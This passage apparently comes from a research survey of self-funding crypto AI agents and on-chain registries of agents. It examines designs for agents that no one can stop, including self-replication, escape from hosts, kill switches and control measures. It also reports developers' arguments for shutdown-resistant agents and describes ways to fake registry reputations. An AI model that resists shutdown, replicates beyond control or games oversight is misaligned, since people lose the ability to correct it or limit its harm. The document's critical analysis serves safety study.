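The agents on Spore.fun raised money without a sponsor, but people repaired the method they used to raise it. Phala therefore overstates their independence when it advertises Spore.fun as a place where agents "evolve without human intervention". Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need such constant protection are really evolving in the wild. The problem for condition 7 is more practical, because without the patches the later agents would probably have had no money for rent.

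### How long $114,072 would last

According to Hu and Rong, self-funding worked as designed once the agents were running. They don't report the original agent's hosting bill or whether its wallet held dollars, Solana's currency or its own coin, and how long the agent could keep running depends on both.

Qu and colleagues give one language model price, about a dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, or $24 a day. The original Spore.fun agent wrote about 143 posts a day, so that budget would allow 17 cents per post, which is probably more than a post needs. The hosting prices in the table are assumptions, ranging from the price of a small virtual machine to that of a large one with several graphics processors.

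| Hosting per hour (assumed) | Total with model fees | Wallet held in dollars | Wallet held in the agent's own coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1.10 | 11.8 years | 8 months |
| $1 | $2 | 6.5 years | 4 months |
| $5 | $6 | 2.2 years | 6 weeks |
| $10 | $11 | 14 months | 3½ weeks |

The last column uses the coin's price in November 2026. The coin's total value had halved to about $561,000 by July 2025, according to the price tracker Mobula, and CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* put it at $61,630 in late November 2026. If the wallet had held only this coin and the agent had spent none of it, $114,072 would have shrunk to about $6,400. The agent couldn't have found buyers at even that value, because less than seven cents' worth of the coin had traded in the previous 24 hours.

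So the same wallet might have paid for more than a decade of hosting or less than a month. An agent can protect itself by exchanging its coins for dollar-pegged crypto tokens while people are still buying them, although the issuers can freeze those tokens.

It is unclear whether the original agent is still running. Its coin stays on Solana whether or not the agent exists, so the coin's price doesn't show whether the agent is running. The Grid's *Spore*, a directory entry, lists the project as active, but directory entries often outlast projects. As Hu and Rong describe the deletion rule, a coin has to reach $500,000 only once, so its later collapse would not have made the agent delete itself.

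### Conway Research's Automaton

An agent might have a steadier income if it sold something people wanted for its own sake. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, Sigil Wen announced the open-source program Automaton in February 2026 and called it the first AI to earn its existence and replicate without a human. The program's README, Conway Research's *Automaton*, makes the weaker claim that the program "can" earn its existence.

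When the program first starts, it creates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to obtain an account with Conway Cloud, which sells servers and access to language models. It then follows a "genesis prompt" written by its creator. How it runs depends on the credit it has left:

- With a normal balance, it uses a leading model and all its functions.
- With a low balance, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks.
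- With a critical balance, it makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any source of revenue.
- With a balance of zero, it stops.

This mechanism controls spending. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), an automaton can pay for computing, domain names and its own model calls without a person approving each step. According to the README, income comes from "honest work that others voluntarily pay for", but the README gives no example. It also includes a command that lets the creator add funds, and an automaton whose creator has to keep using that command still has a sponsor.

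Automatons would fail other conditions even if they earned enough. The README does not mention enclaves, so whoever runs Conway Cloud's machines could presumably read an automaton's wallet key. The creator also has the right to inspect every change an automaton makes to its code.

In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis gives figures for one agent on Conway Cloud. The post is signed by the agent, under the name Fortune Cat, though a person could just as easily have written it. After more than 230 hours, the agent had about $7.61 in credits and had started 371 worker agents, all of which had stopped. At a dollar an hour for continuous use of its model, MiniMax M2.5, its credits would have lasted less than eight hours, but it had taken only about 160 turns and was evidently idle most of the time. The post lists four revenue models "that actually work" but gives no earnings for any of them, and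 it ends with a request for tips.

### Sovra and other agents on EigenCloud

Sovra, an AI cartoonist that runs in an enclave, has a clearer way of earning money. EigenCloud's launch post, *Sovra* (19 February 2026), describes an auction the agent holds every six hours. People bid in dollar-pegged crypto tokens and propose a subject for the cartoon, and the highest bidder wins unless the agent's checks reject the proposal. Sovra has no crypto token of its own, so its income doesn't depend on speculation.

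The launch post is inconsistent about whether Sovra's income covers its costs. One part describes the agent as already paying for its computing, but the roadmap lists "It pays for its own compute and inference" as work still to be done and plans an auction of revenue rights "once earning > spend". Sovra was therefore probably running at a loss when it launched. The roadmap also includes giving the agent control of its X account, delaying code updates and renouncing ownership.

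A later post, EigenCloud's *Building for the Agentic Era*, again claims that Sovra pays for its own computing, and adds that Sovra manages its money "within the boundaries set by its developer". Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, wrote in April 2026 that Sovra was earning commissions, but gave no amounts. It also reported a plan to move the X credentials and wallets fully into the enclave.

To cover the $2 an hour used earlier, four auctions a day would have to bring in an average of $12 each. Sovra's real costs are probably higher. Its repository lists paid services for text, images, video and speech, and each cartoon may use several of them.

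EigenCloud's directory, *The sovereign AI agent era is here*, lists 22 agents and describes only Sovra as earning for its survival. According to the research firm Sacra, developers who use the company's AgentKit give a new agent some dollar-pegged tokens before they deploy it. This gift is compatible with condition 7 if the developer can't take it back. But AgentKit also lets developers pay for computing and model calls by credit card, and an agent that depends on someone's card still has a sponsor.

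None of these sources shows an agent covering its costs with fees for its work. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post in which a developer claimed that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $1.19 an hour before any costs, barely more than the price they give for running MiniMax M2.5.

### Four levels of self-sovereignty

Qu and colleagues divide the path from an ordinary agent to a self-sovereign one into four levels. The agent becomes harder for people to stop at each level.

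| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with tools that a sponsor pays for | Cancel its accounts or end the program |
| 2 | Earn at least as much as it costs | Shut down its host |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other machines | Shut down copies faster than it starts them |
| 4 | Change its code and strategy when conditions change | No single party can |

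An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over a period such as a week at least covers its costs, or E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry. The costs are, in order, model calls, outside tools, servers and storage, blockchain fees, and failed attempts. People often overlook the cost of failed attempts. If an agent completes only one job in ten, each payment has to cover ten attempts.

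Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee survival, because revenue is irregular. Suppose an agent costs $24 a day to run, has $240 in its wallet, and each day has a one-in-ten chance of completing a job that pays $300. Its expected revenue is $30 a day, so it meets the condition. But without income its savings last only ten days, and it has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of earning nothing in that time. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent needs reserves as well as a profit.

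Level 3 depends on whether the agent starts copies faster than others shut them down, which Qu and colleagues write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. Even if this holds on average, all the copies may still be shut down. If each copy starts an average of three others a year and the shutdown rate averages two a year per copy, then in the simplest model a line that begins with one copy has a two-in-three chance of dying out. If it begins with five copies, the chance falls to 13 per cent, as long as the shutdowns are independent.

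By May 2025, 13 new agents had started at Spore.fun and 13 agents had stopped. Its offspring also would not have qualified as level 3 copies. A level 3 copy receives the agent's keys and memory and continues its work, whereas each Spore.fun offspring had its own wallet and coin and inherited only its parent's settings. If the original agent had stopped, a surviving grandchild could not have posted from the original's account.

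Navir, as its makers describe it, comes closer to level 3. P2P Foundation's *Sovereignty in Machine Intelligence* quotes their claim that it rents machines around the world on the Akash Network, pays for them with money from its own crypto token, and automatically starts a replacement when one fails. If that is accurate, Navir depends less on its hosts than Spore.fun's agents did, but it depends just as much on token traders.

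Projects don't necessarily reach the levels in order. Automaton has functions for starting new agents and editing its own code, which belong to levels 3 and 4, but there is no evidence that it has reached level 2. An agent that doesn't cover its costs will run out of money faster if it copies itself.

### What prevents agents from supporting themselves

Qu and colleagues argue that the most basic obstacle is that agents often fail to finish paid work to a professional standard. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which agents attempted real freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. Manus, one of the best agents at the time, completed 2.5 per cent of them successfully. Models have improved since then, so the rate today is probably much higher.

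There is also no good test of whether agents make a profit. Benchmarks usually measure whether an agent completes a task, not whether the payment would exceed the cost of completing it. Model prices are falling, but agents that work through long tasks use far more text per job. In a related criticism, Allen and colleagues write that the industry has shown that crypto payments for agents are feasible, and now has to demonstrate with numbers that these payments are better than the centralized alternatives.

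Long jobs create a further problem because an agent builds on its own earlier output. If it misreads a client's request in the first hour, all its later work may be worthless. An agent that modifies itself has the same problem over a longer period. A change that helps it win one kind of job may make it worse at another, and with no person checking, it may not notice until its income falls. Qu and colleagues propose that agents test each change in isolation and restore the old version if results get worse, but they consider reliable self-modification an unsolved problem.

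They answer the economic objection by pointing out that an agent needs to be profitable only at one narrow task, or only some of the time. The first point is convincing, since drawing cartoons for paying customers may well be enough for Sovra. The second works only if the agent's savings last from one profitable period to the next, because an agent that has lost its server can't restart itself when business improves.

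### Sponsors, customers and traders

An agent that earns its own money still depends on people. Whether they control it depends on how many there are and how easily the agent could replace them. If an agent has costs of $24 a day and income of $30, a customer who supplies more than a fifth of that income can make it lose money by leaving, and can use that threat to make demands. If a hundred customers each pay 30 cents a day, none of them has that power. Like a shop, such an agent depends on its customers without being run by them, so it meets condition 7, although a boycott could still ruin it.

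Agents funded by their own coins are in a weaker position, because one large holder can lower the value of the whole treasury by selling. Snipers at Spore.fun could ruin an agent's launch without any control over what the agent did.

Customers can also influence an agent through what they order. The winner of each Sovra auction chooses the subject of a cartoon, within the limits of the agent's checks. A rich bidder could win all four daily auctions and decide what every commissioned cartoon shows. The agent would then pay its own bills, as condition 7 requires, but an outsider would dictate much of its work, which condition 3 rules out.

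A deployer could also be one of the customers. Blockchain records show which address paid an agent but not who owns the address. Someone who wanted his agent to appear self-supporting could use anonymous wallets to bid for its cartoons or buy its coin, and stop paying when he wanted the agent to stop. An attestation quote from the enclave would not reveal this. Payments from many addresses would be better evidence that the agent supports itself, but one person can create as many addresses as he likes.

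The company that sells the hosting also has some control over the agent. Phala, Conway Research and EigenCloud each promote self-supporting agents and sell the computing that those agents pay for. They profit when people believe in such agents, which is a reason to want published accounts. They can also raise their prices, and an agent that can't move to another provider has to pay whatever its host charges.

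Developers may also keep some control. Qu and colleagues expect the first profitable agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus, because these arrangements give people a reason to build such agents. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the agents by withdrawing the money. If each agent has its own wallet and pays only a share of its surplus, the developer can't do this without access to the wallet's key.

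By May 2025, traders had replaced the sponsor as the source of funding at Spore.fun, and the original agent had enough money in its wallet to operate for some time without any one trader. But its developers could still use the kill switch, regardless of how much money it had.

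## On-chain registries of attested agents

To check an agent's claim of independence, a stranger needs its attestation quote, source code and public key. tee_hee_he's makers published these across several web pages. A patient person can gather them, but another program hiring the agent probably can't. A registry on a blockchain would give both one place to find them.

The best-known design is ERC-8004, or "Trustless Agents", a proposed standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) lists three grounds for trusting an unfamiliar agent: reviews from its clients, checks by validators who stake money and rerun its work, and enclave attestation. The standard was still a draft in May 2026, according to Quicknode, which runs an online directory of registered agents.

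### The three registries of ERC-8004

The standard describes three smart contracts, with one set for each blockchain.

| Registry | What it stores | Who can write to it | In use on Ethereum in May 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token for each agent, with a link to a registration file | Anyone can add an agent; its owner and the owner's approved operators can edit the entry | Yes |
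| Reputation | Reviews in the form of a number, with optional tags | Anyone except the agent's owner and operators | Yes |
| Validation | A validator's verdict on a check, from 0 to 100 | The owner or an operator requests a check; only the validator they name can answer | No |

The token is an NFT, a one-of-a-kind asset that its owner can sell or give away. The registration file gives the agent's name, a description, the web addresses where clients can reach it, and the kinds of trust it supports, such as "tee-attestation". The owner writes this file, so an agent can list attestation without having produced a quote. The official text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, states that the standard cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

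Reviews are weak evidence of independence, because a satisfied client can't tell who else holds the agent's password. Evidence from an enclave belongs in the Validation Registry, but Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working copy of it on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base up to 13 May 2026. When 0G Labs (2026) announced in July that the standard was available on its own blockchain, it listed only the other two registries.

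The delay seems to come partly from disagreement about enclaves. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, which documents a copy of the contracts on the Filecoin blockchain, says the validation rules are still under discussion "with the TEE community". *ERC-8004 TEE Agent* is an early enclave implementation whose developer stopped maintaining it and warned that the standard team's views on enclaves may not match his work.

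### From a new key to a signed reply

Companies that sell enclave hosting have meanwhile built registries of their own. Phala's *ERC-8004 TEE Agent Template* combines an Identity Registry with two extra contracts, a TEERegistry and a Verifier. They run on Base Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no value. An agent goes through these steps:

1. It derives its wallet key inside the enclave from its web domain and a "salt", a value that the deployer sets at launch. The deployer knows both, but presumably can't calculate the key from them, because dstack's key service also uses its root key.

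2. Someone sends the wallet a little ETH for fees. The agent registers in the Identity Registry, which costs 0.0001 ETH, and receives an ID number.

3. It requests a quote that contains its public key and submits the quote to the Verifier.

4. If the quote passes, the TEERegistry records the attestation, and a visitor can match it to the agent's identity entry.

5. A client sends the agent a request, gets a signed reply, and checks the signature against the registered key.

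The fourth step can happen in two ways. A contract can verify the quote itself, which is what De Rossi and colleagues had in mind for enclaves. *tee interop*, a project that connects enclaves from different makers, has a verifier of this kind that returns the measurement, the public key and any extra data from the quote. This takes a lot of computation, and each block has a maximum, called the gas limit. In *ERC-8004*, the standard's discussion thread, a developer from the company Sparsity warned that on-chain verification can easily exceed that limit and suggested verifying in batches elsewhere.

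The other way is to have an outside program do the check and report the result. Oasis, a blockchain platform with its own enclave hosting, provides a validator program that answers each request with a copy of the agent's enclave record from the Oasis blockchain. The client then relies on whoever runs that program, and on Oasis having checked the enclave properly.

Phala's beginner's tutorial, *Deploy ERC-8004 Agent in 5 Minutes*, shows how little a successful registration can mean. The developer starts a virtual machine on Intel's TDX, logs in with a password, and launches the agent from a terminal inside that machine. The agent then registers its key and attestation on a test network. The quote can be genuine, but anyone with access to that terminal could presumably read the agent's key or edit its code after registration. Condition 1 fails, and a visitor would find out only by looking up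 what the measurement stands for.

Phala's template has a separate procedure for production, in which the deployer supplies the code repository's address and exact version as encrypted secrets at launch. This procedure has a different weakness. If the measurement leaves out those values, it is the same for every agent built from the template, whatever code the agent runs.

### What an entry establishes

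An entry backed by a verified quote supports only the claim that, by a certain block, a program with measurement M, running in an enclave that passed the check, had put public key K in its quote. If the code behind M never reveals the private key, later signatures that verify under K come from that program or from an approved successor that inherited the key.

The entry doesn't show that the code is harmless or, if an outside provider answers the agent's prompts, which language model it uses.

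Registration also doesn't show that the quote is fresh. A deployer could request a quote in March, switch the machine off in April and register the quote in June, and the blockchain would show only the June date. A registry can prevent this by requiring the quote to contain the hash of a recent block, which nobody could have known in March. Even a fresh quote becomes outdated after registration, so the agent has to renew it regularly, as NEAR's Shade Agents must when their registrations expire.

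### Who owns the entry

The owner of the token controls how clients find the agent. The owner can replace the registration file, and with it the web address where the agent receives requests, at any time and without authorization from the enclave.

The owner also controls a field called `agentWallet`, which holds the agent's payment address. According to Quicknode, clients should check the agent's signatures against this address, not the owner's. Chain.Love explains that the field initially holds the owner's address and that anyone who changes it must prove control of the new wallet. The rules don't require consent from whoever controls the old wallet.

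A human owner can redirect the agent's listed address. The owner could enter the enclave's key as `agentWallet`, let the agent collect good reviews for six months, then replace the key with a personal wallet and point the web address at an ordinary server. Clients who check only `agentWallet` would find that every signature matches, and the reviews would remain because they belong to the ID number. The real agent would keep running in its enclave with its key and its money, but new clients would no longer reach it. A client could detect the switch by comparing `agentWallet` with the key in a separate enclave registry such as Phala's.

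Selling the token has a safeguard that this kind of redirection lacks. The contract clears `agentWallet` on every transfer, so the buyer must enter a wallet and can't inherit the previous signing key by accident. The buyer still gets the ID number and the reviews. Another Ethereum proposal, *ERC-8217*, would tie an agent's entry to a second NFT, so that the agent's identity passes to whoever buys that NFT.

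An agent can avoid a human owner by registering from its own wallet, as Phala's template appears to do. Its published code should then contain no way to transfer the token. If the wallet's key is lost, nobody can correct the entry. Many entries belong to companies instead. Brickken's *x402 agent transfer ownership* explains that in one mode of its service, the company owns its customers' entries until they ask for a transfer.

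Even an agent that owns its entry depends on whoever maintains the registry. Chain.Love's contracts are upgradeable, so the account that can upgrade them could presumably change the ownership rules for every agent at once.

### Placeholders and fake reviews

Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 entries on three blockchains between late January and 13 May 2026. Most of them don't lead to a working agent.

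| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid registration file with at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| File names some kind of trust | 4.2% | 73.4% | 10.6% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 7 per cent of all entries had a valid file that listed a service. On Ethereum, more than half of the entries had no link to a file, and nearly half came from batch transactions that registered up to 182 agents at once.

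Nobody appears to have published the share of entries that carry an attestation. The share in the standard's own Validation Registry was zero on these three blockchains because the registry didn't exist there. The third row of the table can't be used instead, because it includes agents that only promise to collect reviews, and owners fill in the field themselves. The high figure for BNB Smart Chain probably reflects copying, since two templates account for 85 per cent of the agents there that have a usable description. Some agents may have attestations in separate registries or publish attestation quotes on their own websites, and a count of ERC-8004 events would miss both.

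*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives a larger total of 386,665 entries and 527,270 reviews on 26 blockchains. It counts far more entries on BNB Smart Chain (238,206) than Xiong and colleagues do, but fewer on Base (about 40,600) and fewer than half as many reviews on BNB Smart Chain. The two studies must define entries or reviews differently, so the difference between their totals doesn't measure growth.

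Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if their wallets had received their first coins from the same source. This may wrongly flag some people, such as customers who withdrew from the same exchange wallet, but other evidence also suggests coordination. The largest groups reused the same scores and tags across many agents, and at least 98.7 per cent of reviews on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

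Faking a reputation is also cheap. The contract summarizes an agent's reviews as a plain average, and a review can be almost any number, including a negative one. An attacker can move an agent's average from m to a target τ with a single review of value (n + 1)τ − nm, where n is the number of existing reviews. The most reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, so one review of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. The median fee for a review on Base was $0.0027. Clients can restrict the average to reviewers they trust, but the services that were supposed to rate reviewers don't exist yet.

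### The case for registries, and the trust they require

A working registry of attested agents would still be useful. A smart contract could check an agent's key before paying the agent, with no human involved. Nobody can delete a quote's hash once it is on the blockchain, so a deployer can't quietly withdraw an embarrassing quote. A registry could also list the measurements that skilled reviewers have approved.

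The objection is that clients then need to trust those reviewers and everyone else involved in the registry. A verifier contract doesn't remove that need. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2025) audited contracts that check Intel quotes on a blockchain. An owner decides who may use these contracts, and they compare measurements with an approved list only if someone has turned that check on. Otherwise, they would confirm that an enclave produced the quote, but not which program it ran.

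The rules for validators leave more room for abuse. The agent's owner chooses the validator, and the official text doesn't forbid him from choosing a second wallet of his own and awarding himself 100 points. Only the owner or an operator can request a check, so an outsider who discovers a back door can't record a failed validation. She can leave a bad review, but it would appear among fake ones. A participant in the thread *ERC-8004* objected that an early version let an agent get an easier task validated than the one its client was paying for. Similarly, an enclave agent's owner could have a harmless program validated and send clients to a different one if the clients don't check the signing key.

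The standard lets clients filter verdicts by validator, so they can ignore validators they don't know, but they then have to decide which ones to trust. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* proposes that outside verification providers examine registered agents, which leaves clients to judge the providers. Clients also need to check the tools they use. One from SCRT Labs, which develops for Secret Network, looks up an agent and confirms that it declares a quote, but the step that would verify the quote is marked "Integration placeholder".

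How much clients must trust a validator depends on what the validator is vouching for. If the validator publishes the attestation quote, clients need little trust, because anyone can repeat the calculation that verifies it, and approving a forgery leaves permanent evidence against the validator. Deciding whether the program behind the measurement is free of back doors requires judgment, and two honest reviewers may disagree. A registry score of 100 does not show which of the two the validator checked.

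## Building agents that no one can stop

An unstoppable agent is one that no single party can shut down. Nobody has shown that any of the agents described so far qualifies. Most depended on one host or one model provider, and Spore.fun's developers kept a kill switch. Some developers see the remaining ways to stop an agent as defects that better engineering will remove. Others think they help keep the agent safe.

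### Why developers want them

The main motive for deploying these agents is distrust of people, according to Hu and colleagues, who analyzed their thirteen interviews and ten recorded talks, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and Ethereum. "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do", said one developer. Another asked how anyone who deposits money with an agent can know that nobody will hijack it. Phala promises such protection when it calls tee_hee_he "unruggable", a reference to the rug pull, in which a crypto project's makers disappear with investors' money. The interviewees were mostly developers and founders, so the study doesn't show what depositors want.

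To protect depositors, an agent's deployer must be unable to take their money, but may still be able to switch the agent off. Hu and colleagues write that a kill switch "defeats the purpose of trustlessness" because a human keeps central control, but this doesn't separate the power to stop an agent from the power to take the deposits. Someone with a kill switch could halt a trading agent in a falling market or demand payment for leaving it running. That is still less power than being able to take the deposits, especially if a smart contract lets people withdraw them while the agent is off.

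Resistance to censorship, another motive in the study, does require an agent that is hard to stop. An agent that forwards donations to a banned political party is useful only if the government can't shut it down. But the same design would also prevent a court from stopping an agent that defrauds pensioners, because an enclave protects both agents equally well.

A third hope is that useful services will outlive their makers. The creator of a blockchain social app told Hu and colleagues, "People come and go, but an agent can keep executing the policy". Such a service needs income and several hosts so that it doesn't depend on any one person. A board of trustees could still have the power to close it, as with a charity whose founder has died. Ritual's *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence* treats persistence as a goal in itself and describes the company's aim as intelligence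 that can "persist, act, and compound under its own control".

The tee_hee_he post, by Nous Research and Teleport, also makes a moral argument. It ends by calling AIs "genuine subjects" with values of their own and a right to refuse requests that conflict with their interests. The tone is playful, and it's hard to tell how seriously they mean it. Qu and colleagues find no conclusive evidence that today's language models are self-conscious. Even if some future agent had interests, that would not mean nobody should be able to stop it. Courts can freeze people's accounts even though people have interests and own property.

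The makers also give an artistic motive in the post. They compare an agent under human control to a tightrope walker with a safety rope, and say they want "the AI Philippe Petit", after the man who walked a tightrope between New York's Twin Towers in 1974. But Petit mainly risked his own life, whereas an agent's mistakes mostly harm other people.

The Autonomous TEE Manifesto is about how enclaves are made, though its title may sound like a call for unstoppable agents. In *Project T-TEE*, a thread on the Flashbots forum, a researcher behind the manifesto explains that his group argues for open-source software and hardware in enclave production. Open designs could reduce the need to trust chip makers, but they wouldn't make an agent harder to switch off.

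### Errors that nobody can correct

Allen and colleagues warn of what they call Unstoppable Autonomous Agents. Someone could deploy such an agent on purpose, or an ordinary agent could escape its sandbox and replicate. Either could do harm even if its creator meant none, because the rewards used to train models often don't fully match the intended goal. Allen and colleagues also point to instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as getting more money and avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal.

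The simplest argument against unstoppable agents is that no one can limit the damage from their mistakes. With an ordinary agent, the damage depends on how quickly someone notices the mistake and steps in. Suppose a false memory leads a grants agent with 10 ETH to pay a fraudster 0.1 ETH every day. An operator who checks once a week loses at most 0.7 ETH. If nobody can intervene, the agent pays out all 10 ETH in 100 days.

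False memories of this kind have already occurred. A developer told Hu and colleagues that people spammed a Spore.fun agent with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the coin as its own. The developer of an ordinary agent could have deleted the entry.

Qu and colleagues add that an agent's behavior may get worse over time. An agent that must fund itself and adapts its methods to make money may find that spam or phishing earns more than honest work. It could also hire people for illegal tasks in the physical world. Training a model to respect the law makes this less likely, but Qu and colleagues don't consider it a complete safeguard. The danger is greatest for agents that fund themselves, because those that profit from dishonest work can buy more computing, while honest agents that lose money shut down.

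Some builders share these worries. The creator of the social app valued agents that keep going when people leave, but he also complained that they violate community norms with posts nobody can delete. A developer at a risk-research organization compared the situation to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, said in his summit talk that AI should be the engine and humans the steering wheel.

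Supporters can reply that people with the power to stop an agent also make mistakes and can take bribes. This is a good argument against giving one person that power, but not for removing it entirely, because a wrongly stopped agent can usually start again, while nobody can reverse a blockchain payment.

### Agents whose owners have died

An agent may also lose its supervisor by accident. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) consider agents whose owners have died, lost their keys, or belonged to a DAO whose members stopped taking part. Payments from the agent's wallet continue, so nothing seems to change from outside, but nobody notices or corrects drift in the agent's behavior. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, after domestic animals that live wild.

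Hu and Fangting see three options. People can terminate the agent, though this may be impossible if its makers designed it to be unstoppable. They can let it go free, in which case nobody answers for it. Or someone can inherit it. Hu and Fangting explore inheritance through a fictional Ethereum standard dated 2035, which requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new steward, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

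Hu and Fangting then look for weaknesses in their own proposal, arguing both sides in dialogue with language models. Thieves could have a living owner declared dead and take her agents. An accomplice could conceal a real death. Worst of all, a contract that transfers valuable agents when a particular person dies gives the beneficiary a motive for murder. Stricter checks help against the first two threats, but they also make a verified human identity more valuable to fake. In the last round, an agent sets up a fake human as its owner and in effect inherits itself.

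This is a thought experiment, and its premise is too strong for current agents. Hu and Fangting write that an agent can only go bankrupt, not die, since anyone can revive it decades later by refilling its wallet. An enclave agent whose owner died today would more likely stop working because no one updated it. The scenario is much more plausible for programs that run entirely on a blockchain. Hu and Fangting note that halting The DAO, an investment fund made of smart contracts, took a contested change to the whole Ethereum network in 2016. Few agents would do enough damage to justify another such change.

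### Can anyone build one yet?

Allen and colleagues write that current models can copy themselves on one machine but that replicating onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". Their survey is from August 2026, but this claim relies on a 2025 study by Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. The models in that study could do many parts of the task, such as starting rented machines, but could not complete all of it, and had particular trouble verifying an identity.

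That evidence is now old. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, published in August 2025, made a similar judgment on different grounds. It reported that GPT-5 could complete software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time, and estimated that autonomous replication requires completing tasks that last weeks. Allen and colleagues cite a finding that the length of tasks models can complete has doubled about every seven months, with signs of acceleration. At that rate, models would go from GPT-5's level to a 40-hour working week in about 29 months, or around January 2028. If each doubling took four months, they would reach it around the end of 2026. Replication also depends on how well hosts defend themselves, so neither date is a forecast of when it will happen.

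Newer experiments have gone further than the survey suggests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that some publicly available models completed a full self-replication process, so "out of reach" is too strong as a general description. But the result doesn't directly contradict Black and colleagues, because the experiments ran on a laboratory network without the identity checks and security staff of a commercial cloud. The paper also notes that the most capable models may need specialized hardware, and that current systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate.

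Defenders also still have effective ways to stop such agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines compromised agents that some fear would be "almost unstoppable" and finds "decisive choke points". Defenders can revoke credentials, isolate machines or block outgoing traffic, even if they don't fully understand what triggered an agent. These measures require someone with authority over the machines, though. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that once copies of an agent are loose in an open environment, no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere. Many different companies would then control the choke points.

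An agent could also become unstoppable without being able to replicate itself, if its deployer arranged the copies, money and hosts in advance. The enclave projects are taking this route, which mostly requires engineering. The obstacles are the dependencies described in earlier sections: models, platforms, key services and income. An agent that only moves crypto tokens and uses an open-weight model has fewer of these dependencies than one that posts on X, so it would probably become unstoppable first.

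Most agents on the market are far from independent of their operators. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* surveyed investment agents and found that the vast majority don't trade autonomously. Even for four projects with public blockchain addresses, it could not establish whether people were signing the transactions by hand.

Qu and colleagues would answthat cloud companies and governments can limit how common such agents become but can't prevent them entirely, and that even a few could matter a great deal, as early botnets did. The first point is fair but proves little, because an agent may still fail within months of its launch. The second is a good reason to decide how to stop these agents before anyone builds one.

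### Caps, breakers, expiry dates and shared stop powers

Several designs limit the damage an agent can do without giving one person control of it, but they make the agent less independent. A stop button in the agent's own code breaches part of condition 3, because whoever can press it can dictate one decision, which is to do nothing.

| Mechanism | Condition it gives up | What it protects | Main gap |
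|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap fixed at launch | None | Most of the money | Cheap or slow harm |
| Circuit breaker | None if it resets itself; part of 3 if a person resets it; 5 if the host enforces it | Money, against a sudden drain | Losses before it trips |
| Expiry date | None if the date is fixed; part of 3 if someone must renew it | People the agent affects after its owner has lost interest | Harm before the date |
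| Timed release | 1, from the release onward | The account, against permanent loss | Harm before the release |
| Stop power shared by several people | Part of 3 | Depositors and outsiders | Slow, absent or colluding members |

Allen and colleagues favor spending caps and rate limits on the blockchain because an agent gets a bad reputation only after the money is gone. A cap can also restrain replication. If running one copy costs $48 a day and all copies draw on a wallet with a limit of $100 a day, the agent can pay for only two. The cap no longer restrains replication once copies earn money in their own wallets.

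A circuit breaker suspends an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behavior. It works best with a cap on each payment, since otherwise the first payment may empty the wallet, as happened to Freysa. If no payment can exceed $100 and the breaker trips once an hour's spending reaches $500, the agent loses less than $600 before it stops. The trigger matters too. One developer told Hu and colleagues that Spore.fun's server stops running an agent if its coin's market value falls for two weeks. Market value measures the coin's popularity rather than the harm the agent does, so an agent could run a successful fraud and keep running, and a large holder could shut down a harmless agent by selling.

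An expiry date that a living person has to renew is a simpler way to deal with feral agents than inheritance. Nobody needs to prove that the owner has died, because the agent stops when the renewals stop. However, a useful service also ends if its owner falls ill and nobody else can renew it, and a thief with the renewal key can keep a bad agent running. The rule should be in the contract that holds the money, where the agent can't edit it, and the contract should return deposits when the date passes. A timed release of credentials doesn't stop the agent, and it helps only if a human is still there to use them.

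An agent whose stop power is shared fits the definition of an unstoppable agent, since no single party can stop it. Suppose any three of five keyholders can freeze an agent by acting together, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency. The chance that too few respond is 0.9 per cent. If each also has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt and could abuse the power is also 0.9 per cent. With a single keyholder, both risks would be 10 per cent. These figures assume that whether one keyholder is unreachable or corrupt does not affect the chances for the others.

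The group should only be able to freeze the agent, not spend its money or change its code. One developer in the study wanted human "counselors" who could veto risky actions. A veto weakens condition 3 more than a freeze does, because it lets people steer the agent, much as a router can by discarding answers.

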